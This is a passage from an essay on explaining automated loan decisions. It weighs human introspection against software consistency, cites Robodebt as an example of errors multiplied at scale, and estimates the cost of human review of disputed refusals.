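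Doubts about human self-knowledge matter little in the loan officer's case, because Ana's letter and the rerun formula settle the dispute whether or not he understands his own motives. Those doubts matter much more if he has to judge something harder to check, such as whether Ana seems trustworthy. He could then mistake his dislike of her for a sound reason, as the students did with the teacher. An applicant shouldn't have to rely on his introspection, so written criteria and a second reader would help.

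### Decisions in great numbers

The case for replacing human reason-givers is strongest when an organisation makes far more decisions than its staff could explain. Software can send Ana an explanation within seconds and give the same explanation to the next applicant with the same figures, whereas two underwriters might not even agree on the decision. Stewart also points out that identical decisions across thousands of cases create patterns that people can verify, which individual human decisions do not.

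But consistency also multiplies mistakes. A careless loan officer affects only their own applicants, whereas Robodebt applied one bad rule to hundreds of thousands of people.

Whether human review costs too much depends on how many cases need it. Suppose the lender refuses 100,000 applicants a year and a careful review takes 20 minutes. Reviewing every refusal would take about 33,000 hours, or the work of 20 full-time employees. One person working at employee 418's pace of four seconds per case could approve all the refusals in 111 hours, or about three weeks. But if only 5% of those applicants disputed their refusals, reviewing those cases carefully would take about 1,700 hours a year, roughly one full-time job. Even at an hour per dispute, three employees could handle them.

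Cost is therefore a good reason not to have a person write every refusal letter, but a poor reason not to have one answer the applicants who object. The lender would also need to give applicants enough information to object. If Ana's letter mentioned only her short time in her job, she probably wouldn't object, and the lender wouldn't discover its mistake.
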